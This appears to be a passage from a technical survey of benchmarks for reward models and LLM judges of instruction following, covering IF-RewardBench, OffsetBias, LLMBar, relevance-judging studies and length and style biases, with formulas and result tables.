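In March 2026, Wen and colleagues published a benchmark that aims to fix several of these limitations. It has 842 instructions: 393 single requests, 202 that depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and 247 that come with a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot). They collected instructions from 14 existing benchmarks and from real use of a chat service, and had a language model write more. Each instruction has a human-corrected checklist of its constraints, with 5.4 constraints on average.

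For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. Wen and colleagues dropped responses that were not used in any comparison, leaving 6,011. To check whether each response met each constraint, they used the source benchmark's verifiers where it supplied them. Otherwise, two annotators from a group of 22 judged this independently. They agreed 92% of the time, and an inspector settled the rest.

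The next step was to turn the checkmarks into preferences. The obvious way is to count how many constraints each response meets, but that treats every constraint as equally important. Wen and colleagues use Pareto dominance instead. Let $j_{uk}$ be 1 if response $u$ meets constraint $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Response $v$ is better than response $u$ only if

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for at least one } k$$

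The better response meets every requirement the worse one meets, plus at least one more. Suppose we add two requirements to the egg question, so that the user wants three egg-laying animals that are not birds, in alphabetical order, in at most five words.

| Response | No birds | Alphabetical | At most five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Platypus, salmon, sea turtle." | yes | yes | yes |
| B: "Sea turtle, platypus, salmon." | yes | no | yes |
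| C: "Ostrich, penguin, robin." | no | yes | yes |
| D: "An ostrich, a penguin and a robin." | no | yes | no |

The rule ranks four of the six possible pairs. A beats the other three, and C beats D. B and C each break one constraint, and the rule doesn't rank them. It doesn't rank B and D either. B meets two constraints and D only one, but D has the alphabetical order that B lacks. Most people would surely prefer B, which at least names the right kind of animal, but excluding such pairs avoids arguments about how to weight the constraints.

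Annotators then reviewed the remaining pairs and discarded the doubtful ones, including pairs where the worse response was better written or differed a lot in style. They kept about 71%, or 9,145 pairs. The better responses average 1,276 characters and the worse ones 1,248, and the better response is longer in 49% of pairs. A preference for length or polish therefore can't explain much of a scorer's error on IF-RewardBench. But the benchmark also doesn't test the cases where polish would most mislead a scorer, because the annotators removed them.

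Using one writer per instruction also matches GRPO training, where the compared responses come from one policy and tend to be similar in style and overall quality.

### Two tasks and two measures

Wen and colleagues test scorers in two ways. In constraint assessment, the judge receives the checklist and decides whether the response meets each item. In overall assessment, scorers get no checklist. A judge compares the responses two at a time, and the Elo method combines its verdicts into a ranking, while a reward model gives each response a score.

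Kendall's tau measures how well a ranking agrees with the annotators' preferences. If $C$ is the number of pairs that the scorer puts in the right order and $D$ the number it reverses, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A perfect ranking has a tau of 1, a random one about 0, and a fully reversed one −1. In the egg example, a judge that puts C above A and gets the other three pairs right has a tau of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Wen and colleagues use a variant, tau-b, that adjusts for ties. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

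For the checklist they also report how well judges detect violations, with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall, $R$, is the share of real violations that the judge reports. The four egg responses contain four violations. If a judge reports three violations and two are real, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.57.

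A second F1 score covers the constraints that responses meet, but it is not very informative. Responses in the benchmark meet 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 without finding any violations. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.845 and Qwen-3-32B scored 0.853.

### What the scorers did

The first two columns of figures below are for constraint assessment and the last is for overall assessment.

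| Scorer | F1 for violations | Tau with checklist | Tau, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.744 | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
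| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not applicable | not applicable | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.124 |

The Skywork model's tau of 0.133 is far below Gemini 3 Flash's 0.513 on the same task. That is the fair comparison, because Gemini 3 Pro (0.609) and the humans (0.755) had a checklist. A tau of 0.133 means the reward model orders about 57% of pairs correctly, and no other dedicated reward model did better. The last reward model in the table is Malik and colleagues' own. The judges had one advantage, since their prompt told them to put instruction following first and a reward model can't be given that instruction.

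General models are weakest at detecting violations. Humans also make mistakes at this, and Gemini 3 Pro scores within 0.07 of them, or within 0.02 when the instruction depends on earlier conversation. The open models in the table score much further below humans. These results are for models from late 2025, and the best current judges have probably closed some of the gap.

Wen and colleagues suggest that judges do worse without a checklist because they have trouble finding the constraints in complex instructions. The breakdown by type of instruction supports this for long conversations and system prompts, but not for single requests, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.561 with a checklist and 0.589 without one, and GPT-5-mini scored the same either way. A good judge can apparently find the requirements in a single prompt without a checklist, and makes its mistakes when checking whether a response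 meets them.

Some low scores on system prompts reflect a disagreement about whose instruction takes priority and have little to do with missed details. Fifty of the 247 instructions come from IHEval, a benchmark where the system prompt and the user often contradict each other. In one item, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The labels give the system prompt priority. On these items DeepSeek-V3.2 had a tau of −0.474 and the Skywork model −0.489, so they usually preferred the response that obeyed the user. Without these items the Skywork model's average would rise to roughly 0.18, which is still poor.

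### Which constraints are hard to judge

Judges are most reliable on numerical and format constraints, such as a word limit or a bulleted list. They are least reliable on style and on what Wen and colleagues call situation, such as an instruction to answer as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The gap between judges and humans is also widest on these two types. A yes-or-no verdict may not suit them, because a response can partly meet the constraint, for example by sounding somewhat like Churchill.

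Judges also have trouble with conditional instructions. One example asks for a description of a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise, so the judge has to work out which requirement applies before checking it. Accuracy also falls as the number of constraints grows and when a conversation reaches four or more turns. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helps, and voting over repeated verdicts helps a little.

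Responses from stronger writers are also harder to judge, because they break fewer constraints and differ less from each other. If a policy improves during training while its scorer stays the same, the scorer will have to make more of these hard comparisons.

### Whether the older benchmarks are used up

Wen and colleagues remark that LLMBar and RewardBench 2 are approaching saturation, leaving good scorers little room to improve. That seems right for LLMBar. On its Adversarial set, Gemini 3 Flash reached 88.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Skywork reward model each reached 88.1%, while experts agree with each other on 95% of the items. The remark also fits RewardBench 2's Focus subset, where the best scores are already higher than the quality of the labels justifies.

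It fits Precise IF less well. Wen and colleagues compared difficulty by accuracy on single pairs, which is an easier test than picking the best of four responses. A judge with an independent 92.6% chance of winning each of the three comparisons ranks the right response first only 79.4% of the time, which is also Gemini 3 Flash's score. That leaves room for improvement on about one prompt in five, which is a fair amount given that verifiers supplied the labels.

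The Skywork model's accuracy varies widely with how the wrong response fails. It gets 88% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right, where the wrong response usually answers a different question or answers badly. It gets about 57% right on IF-RewardBench, where both responses come from the same model and differ in whether they meet a constraint.

### Do the scores predict which response a judge picks?

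Wen and colleagues ran a best-of-8 test to see whether their benchmark matters in practice. They took 300 new instructions from a chat service, had one of the 16 models write eight responses to each, and had 15 scorers choose the best. Annotators had checked every response against its constraints, so the researchers could measure the quality of a choice by the share of constraints the chosen response met.

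IF-RewardBench predicted which scorers would choose better responses in a best-of-8 test more accurately than the older benchmarks did. In 96 of the 105 pairs formed from 15 scorers, the scorer with the higher overall tau on IF-RewardBench also chose better responses. The count is 85 for LLMBar's Adversarial set, 84 for Precise IF and 83 for the IFBench judge test. Some of this advantage comes from shared design, because the best-of-8 test used the same 16 writers, kind of checklist and annotation procedure as IF-RewardBench.

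The choice of scorer made a modest difference in the test. The responses GPT-5-mini chose met 85.7% of their constraints, the highest share. Those chosen by Llama 3.1 8B, whose overall tau was zero, met 79.6%, presumably about what a random pick would give. The Skywork model's choices met 81.7%, about a third of the way from Llama's share to GPT-5-mini's. With 300 instructions, differences of a point or so between scorers could easily be noise. The test also involved choosing only once among finished responses, whereas training a policy applies the scorer at every update.

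## Cases where judges prefer the familiar or associated answer

A scorer that misses a broken requirement still has to rank the responses, and it may favour the answer it associates with the prompt, such as "They weigh the same" for the altered riddle about feathers and bricks. The tests that come closest to isolating this error are small, and researchers wrote many of the cases by hand.

### A benchmark made from judge errors

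Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, ran six judges on existing benchmarks such as LLMBar and read the cases the judges got wrong. The judges included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3. When several errors seemed to have a common cause, the researchers tested that explanation on more examples, some from test sets and some they wrote themselves. They kept the explanation if the pattern consistently lowered accuracy and dropped it if most judges still chose correctly. Six explanations remained, and the examples became EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs. The researchers edited each pair until they unanimously agreed that one response was objectively right and the other showed the intended pattern.

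Two of the six categories, length and concreteness (a preference for citations, numbers and technical terms), are about how a response is written, and the other four are about which question it answers. Park and colleagues found that one of their own judges became less accurate on LLMBar when the wrong response was more than twice as long as the right one. They therefore kept each response less than twice as long as the other in every category except length. This makes length an unlikely explanation for errors in those categories, but judges may still have preferred the more polished response.

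In the familiar knowledge category, the wrong response gives a well-known fact or saying that resembles what the user asked about. LLMBar's question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" would belong here if the wrong response explained the usual idiom, "bigger fish to fry".

A nested instruction is a question or request inside text the user supplies. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of "Which bird lays the largest egg?" The response "The ostrich" answers the question correctly but doesn't translate it.

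Content continuation is similar, except that the wrong response continues the user's text. In one example, the user asks for a title for a story about a penguin that leaves her egg on the ice, and the wrong response is the story's next paragraph. Park and colleagues suggest that judges may favour such responses because the text they have just read is likely to be followed by a continuation.

The "empty reference" category covers requests that refer to a text but don't include one. The code for NCSOFT's *OffsetBias* has an example in which the user writes only "explain like im 5". The right response asks what to explain, while the wrong one describes, in childlike language, special cells that might treat prostate cancer.

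The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50%. The last three rows are reward models.

| Scorer | Familiar knowledge | Nested instruction | Content continuation | Empty reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8 | 33.3 | 87.5 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.0 | 66.7 | 95.8 | 65.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45.8 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 3.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 69.2 |
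| Starling-RM-34B | 50.0 | 41.7 | 91.7 | 84.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 84.6 |

These percentages are imprecise because the benchmark's categories have only 12 to 17 pairs each, and the four in the table have 12 or 13. Park and colleagues doubled the number of verdicts by showing every pair in both orders, but two verdicts on the same pair are hardly independent. A reward model scores each response separately, so its two verdicts are always the same. GPT-3.5's 33.3% on nested instructions is 8 right verdicts out of 24. A judge flipping a coin for each verdict would get 8 or fewer right about 8% of the time, so this score is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 prefers the nested answer.

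Mixtral got 3 of 24 verdicts right on nested instructions and 1 of 26 on empty references, results that are harder to attribute to luck. The cases came from the errors of six other judges, so their selection doesn't directly explain Mixtral's scores. At least one general model from 2024 preferred these wrong answers.

GPT-4o handled three of the four categories almost perfectly, which suggests that the error was already becoming less common in the best judges by mid-2024. Its 50.0% score on empty references may have little to do with association, since nothing in "explain like im 5" relates to prostate cancer. A judge might prefer a response that attempts the task to one that asks a question, or assume that the user supplied a text that got lost.

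Park and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B as a judge on about 268,000 existing preference examples, with mixed results. Its accuracy rose from 58.3% to 75.0% on familiar knowledge but fell from 41.7% to 29.2% on nested instructions and from 61.5% to 34.6% on empty references. Each change reflects only three to seven verdicts, so the individual figures are weak evidence. Adding counterexamples that the researchers had built for the purpose helped more.

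Hand-made cases like these can show that an error exists, but not how common it is. Park and colleagues chose patterns because judges failed on them, and they acknowledge that real models may rarely write such deceptive responses. For instance, answers to nested questions are probably rare in general chat but more common in a service that mostly translates or edits text that users paste in.

### Instructions that depart from the default

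Zeng and colleagues added a small case study to LLMBar in which some instructions reverse a usual assumption. The case study has an advantage over EvalBiasBench because two of its three tests have a control in which the assumption holds.

One test uses two-digit addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 5 + 8 is written as 14, meaning one nine and four ones. In base 9, 75 + 48 is therefore 134. The wrong response states that it is working in base 9 but adds in base 10 and gets 123. The control instruction asks for the same sum in base 10, so 123 is correct.

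For the second test, the researchers paired a good answer to a question with an unhelpful one that GPT-4 wrote on request. They then changed the instruction to ask for an unhelpful answer, which made the unhelpful one the right choice without changing either response. The third test adds a lexical constraint, such as using exactly 23 words or avoiding the letter f, and has no control.

The table shows accuracy in percent for judges whose prompt included rules that put the instruction first.

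| Judge | Base 10 | Base 9 | Helpful answer wanted | Unhelpful answer wanted | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.9 | 21.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 46.6 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.2 | 20.3 | 28.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 46.3 | 55.6 | 98.3 | 80.5 | 19.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 49.1 | 50.9 | 99.2 | 5.9 | 21.3 |

GPT-4 chose the ordinary decimal solution in 64% of its verdicts when the instruction asked for base 10, and in 79% when it asked for base 9, where that solution is wrong. It evidently favored the familiar arithmetic, since a judge that simply couldn't add in base 9 should have guessed and scored about 50%. Reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4's score from 64% to 84.3% in base 10, but only from 21% to 22.2% in base 9.

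GPT-4's score on base-9 addition rose to 93.5% when the prompt made it first write its own criteria and a reference answer. This is a little surprising, because Zeng and colleagues had picked sums that GPT-4 got wrong unless its prompt contained many worked examples. The criteria may have helped more than the reference answer, but the case study doesn't separate their effects. The other three judges scored near 50% on addition, but their verdicts nearly always changed with the order of the responses, so these scores don't show whether they preferred familiar answers.

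The requests for unhelpful answers give the clearest result. LLaMA-2 picked the helpful answer about 94% of the time when the instruction asked for an unhelpful one. ChatGPT's low score is less informative, because the researchers had used ChatGPT to filter out easy pairs. An earlier version of ChatGPT scored 84.7% when it gave only a verdict and 29.7% when it reasoned first. Zeng and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it often ignored the request for unhelpfulness and answered the usual question of which response is better, correctly arguing that the answer that failed the instruction was more helpful.

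The constraint test is poor evidence that judges prefer associated answers. As in LLMBar's Neighbor set, a weak model wrote the right response and a stronger source supplied the wrong one. The researchers then searched for a constraint that only the weak response happened to meet, which gave 89 pairs. The instruction required meeting the constraint even if quality suffered, yet GPT-4 reached only 55.6% accuracy with its best prompt. A preference for the better-written answer, together with trouble counting words and letters, would explain that result without familiarity.

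### Passages that contain the query's words

Research on web search offers more naturally occurring text. To compare search engines, researchers need to grade how well passages answer queries, and they increasingly use LLMs to do this. The usual scale runs from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect answer). Grade 1 is for a passage that is related to the query but doesn't answer it, which is close to an on-topic response that fails the instruction.

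*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs on 4,222 passages that search systems had returned for 129 queries. Human assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, had already graded the passages. Counting grades 2 and 3 as relevant, the assessors accepted 33% of them. GPT-4 with a basic prompt accepted 53% and was wrong about 44% of those it accepted. GPT-4o accepted 32% and was wrong about 31% of those.

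On average, the passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words, compared with 74% for those it correctly accepted and 69% for those it correctly rejected. Because this is only a correlation, Alaofi and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they inserted each of 53 queries into a string of 100 random words. GPT-4 with the basic prompt graded about 26% of these texts as perfectly relevant. It made this mistake less often with two longer prompts, one asking for an explanation and one about usefulness for a report. It also made the mistake less often when the researchers scattered the query's words through the text instead of inserting the whole query.

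The researchers also added queries to real passages that both the humans and the model had judged irrelevant. This caused more errors across the nine models, though GPT-4 with the basic prompt mostly raised such passages only to grade 1, which is debatable as an error because a passage containing the user's exact query is arguably related to it. GPT-4o made few errors on the nonsense texts. Adding a sentence saying that the passage contained the exact answer had less effect than adding the query, and it did not affect most of the larger models.

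Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested the effects of a query's words and its meaning separately. They took passages that humans and the model had both graded irrelevant and added one of three sentences to the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first sentence explains that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger, which answers the query without using its words. The second uses the words without answering, by presenting "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping. The third is the query itself.

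Yu and colleagues tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the results varied a lot. Gemma graded passages with the empty word-grouping sentence about as highly as those with the real answer, while Qwen mostly gave them a 0. When irrelevant passages began with the bare query, Gemma graded most of them perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. Most models gave passages with the real answer a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words, but an answer surrounded by irrelevant text probably deserves a 2.

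The models made a different kind of error when they compared passages side by side. When one passage was better, they chose the worse one regardless of order in only 4% to 10% of pairs, but their verdict flipped when the order was swapped in 24% to 45%. Most of their errors therefore came from failing to tell the passages apart, and only a few from a stable preference for the worse one.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, offer some contrary evidence from unaltered Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly judged about 70% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100 to be relevant. To test whether word matching was responsible, the researchers scored each article with BM25, a standard formula that gives documents higher scores for containing the query's words, especially rare ones. These scores correlated weakly with the model's estimated probability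 of relevance, at 0.26 in one collection and 0.28 in the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They conclude that the presence of query words doesn't explain these errors well. But the range of articles may have hidden part of the effect. Search systems tend to rank articles highly because they match the query, so the top 100 probably included few with hardly any matching words. Among irrelevant articles ranked between 700 and 800, the error rate fell to a little over half, which fits the idea that articles mislead the model when their words or topic are close to the query. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly accepted only 20% to 22% of the irrelevant articles in the top 100, but it also rejected 28% to 39% of the relevant ones.

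LLMs make similar errors when they choose papers for literature reviews. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a model that included a study of type 1 diabetes solely because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. In another review, a model included a paper on hardware testing even though the exclusion criteria listed hardware testing.

Judges of chatbot responses may not be as sensitive to matching words as relevance judges are. Park and colleagues looked for such an effect after finding an error on a request for the area of a triangle with a base of 5 cm and a height of 6 cm. The right response was "15cm²", and the wrong one was a full sentence that repeated the question's words and gave 30. They dropped word matching as an explanation when it failed their test on further examples. Relevance judges may be more prone to this error because they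 grade how well a passage fits a query, and some passages hardly mention the query's subject. Two responses to the same prompt usually both repeat its main words, so counting those words is less useful to a judge.

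## Length, style and polish as competing explanations

If a prompt asks for egg-laying animals that are "not birds" and a scorer prefers a paragraph about birds to a terse, correct list, the scorer may have failed to account for the words "not birds", or it may favour long, well-written text whatever the prompt. Most of the tests that produced the worst scores can't separate these causes, because the wrong responses were usually also longer and better written.

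Park and colleagues found that one judge was less accurate when LLMBar's wrong response was more than twice as long as the right one. This correlation doesn't show that length caused the drop, because much longer wrong responses in LLMBar often come from a stronger writer and so also tend to be more polished.

The hand-made pairs for length are more informative, though there are only 17. In each, the wrong response is longer. GPT-4o got 91.2% of its verdicts right, Llama 3 70B 61.8%, GPT-3.5 20.6% and LLaMA-2-70B none. Length was clearly the bigger problem for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, which scored 47.1% on these pairs and 91.7% on familiar knowledge.

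### Length in early training runs

Length has been a suspected explanation since the first widely used reward models. By 2023 developers knew that models trained on reward scores wrote longer answers, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of data: long answers to general questions, technical answers and conversations. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word-pieces).

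The researchers then grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. If training had taught the model to write better answers of the same length, most of the total gain should have appeared within the bands. The share that did was only 2% for general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical answers.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 56% of the time on general questions, against 58% for the model trained with a real reward model. On conversations the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favoured length too, but that can't fully explain the results. The longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48% of comparisons on general questions, even though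 those answers were longer than the length-trained model's.

### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a baseline model on 805 instructions. In 2024 the baseline was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which by definition scores 50% against itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same model's win rate rose to 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

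Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of equal length. They first fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ compares the overall quality of the two models, and the last term represents how hard instruction $x$ is. The middle term accounts for length by dividing the difference in length, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, by its typical spread. Applying tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra sentence counts for less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference.

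The second step sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. For example, a hypothetical model might have an overall term of −0.5, a length coefficient of 1, and responses one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, which makes its length term 0.76. Without the instruction term, its raw win rate is σ(−0.5 + 0.76), or 56%. Removing the length term as well lowers it to σ(−0.5), or 38%.

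After the correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was instructed to be concise or detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). The method corrects a model's average score, so it doesn't show whether a particular long response did what its prompt asked.

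### Right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies correctness and style separately. Each of its about 1,300 prompts has a right and a wrong response, mostly written by GPT-4o, and each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, grouped into three conditions. In the easy condition the right response has the richer style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the wrong response has the richer style.

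In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding an empty clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its reward by 0.19, to 4.66.

The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50%. The last three rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

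| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The model in the first row had the best overall result in 2024. It was wrong on 25% of pairs with matching styles and 53% of pairs where style favoured the wrong answer. Presumably, a little under half of its errors in the second group would have happened anyway, and style accounts for the rest. SOLAR showed the opposite pattern, doing best when the right answer was the plainer one.

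By 2025 the strongest reward model had nearly closed the gap, although Land and Bikel's concern that this model family may have been tuned to public benchmarks applies here too. Cheaper models still have the problem. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 42.4% in the hard condition for a Gemma 2 9B reward model trained on an unmodified public set of preference pairs.

RM-Bench's wrong answers mostly contain errors of fact, mathematics or code. They attempt the right task, so the benchmark can't measure how much style matters when a response answers a different question on the same topic. The benchmark's concise responses are summaries, so one that summarises a correct proof may leave out steps that a scorer needs to check the proof.

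### One feature altered at a time

A scorer's preference for a style is a fault only if the people it stands in for don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared scorers with people on the same pairs of responses. The researchers studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite a response to each, exaggerating that feature. The model then rewrote the result back to normal, and the researchers compared the two rewrites so that traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote was taken as the human preference.

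The scorers were four reward models trained on the same public preference data and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The main findings differ a good deal by feature:

- Models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs.
- Models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. LLM judges differed from people more on length than on most other features.
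- Reward models chose jargon and vague answers much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority on over half of those pairs.
- LLM judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. The reward models were close to people on this.

On average across the five features, a strong reward model preferred responses with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36 with winning), while people slightly preferred responses with less of it (−0.12).

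Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. The preference rates are better evidence of bias than this figure, which is harder to interpret. If people are evenly split on a feature, a scorer that always picks the exaggerated version and one that picks at random will both disagree with them about half the time.

Some of the rewrites change content as well as style. The sample answer about exercise lists better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress. The longer version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and names the hormone involved, which some readers would find useful, while the vague version loses information. Every response also addresses the question, so the study measures how much style counts among acceptable answers, not whether it outweighs following the instruction.

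*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) kept the content more constant. In a sample of 30 pairs that differed only in Markdown, four of the five LLM judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time, close to the 57% average for two human raters. The gap between the people and most of the judges conflicts somewhat with the finding that people like lists as much as reward models do, but 30 pairs and two raters are too few to settle the question.

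To test the effect of length, Soumik expanded answers to about 2.8 times their size without adding content. The share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude strongly preferred Markdown but slightly favored the shorter answers, so a single "style bias" would describe its verdicts poorly.

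### Style added to the worse response

JudgeBiasBench, introduced in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether style can overturn a judge's correct verdict. The researchers started with pairs of responses in which people had preferred one. For each of seven features of writing, they had a language model remove the feature from the better response and add it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. Except in the length test, they used only pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten responses and dropped any pair where it no longer agreed with the human label, which left between 291 and 397 pairs per feature.

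They measure how often a right verdict turns wrong:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

BSR stands for bias sensitivity rate. A judge that gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, and then gets 20 of those 80 wrong after the rewriting, has a BSR of 25%. Excluding verdicts that were wrong from the start helps separate a bias towards style from an inability to judge the content. The table shows the rates in percent for five of the features, with two reward models at the bottom.

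| Scorer | Length | Formatting | Citations | Confident tone | Specific detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 45.5 |
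| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 | 18.9 |

Length and formatting misled nearly every scorer the most, while invented citations misled the better scorers surprisingly little. The bottom two rows show that ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of how easily a scorer is misled. Both reward models got about 83% of the original pairs right, but the one Malik and colleagues trained was far easier to mislead.

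The rates overstate the problem for strong scorers, because rewriting also changes some verdicts at random. Across all the changes that apply to reward models, including some unrelated to polish, such as a statement of the writer's race, 288 of the Skywork model's verdicts turned from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that could be chance. The counts were 588 and 161 for Malik and colleagues' model, and 1,087 and 118 for GPT-3.5, which was also tested with changes to the judging prompt. Subtracting the second count from the first may understate the problem, because the filter kept only rewritten pairs that Gemini could still rank correctly, and these may be easier than the originals.

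Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias, in which irrelevant features change the verdict, from judgment error, in which a judge wrongly assesses how well a response does the task. They class the preference for familiar knowledge as a judgment error. Both can affect the verdict on a near miss, as when a judge overlooks a broken requirement and a slight bias toward headings then decides the outcome.

### A two-by-two test

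To separate the causes for near misses, a researcher would need four responses to each prompt, like the plain and polished lists and paragraphs in the egg example. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be a scorer's average rewards for the plain and polished faithful responses, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ its average rewards for the near misses. Three numbers then describe the scorer:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{f_0 + f_1}{2} - \frac{n_0 + n_1}{2}$$

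$$\text{Polish} = \frac{f_1 + n_1}{2} - \frac{f_0 + n_0}{2}$$

$$\text{Interaction} = (n_1 - n_0) - (f_1 - f_0)$$

The first two are main effects, which show how much each factor changes the reward on average. The interaction shows whether polish raises the reward more for near misses than for faithful responses. The rewards below are invented.

| Scorer | $f_0$ | $f_1$ | $n_0$ | $n_1$ | Faithfulness | Polish | Interaction |
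|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.6 |

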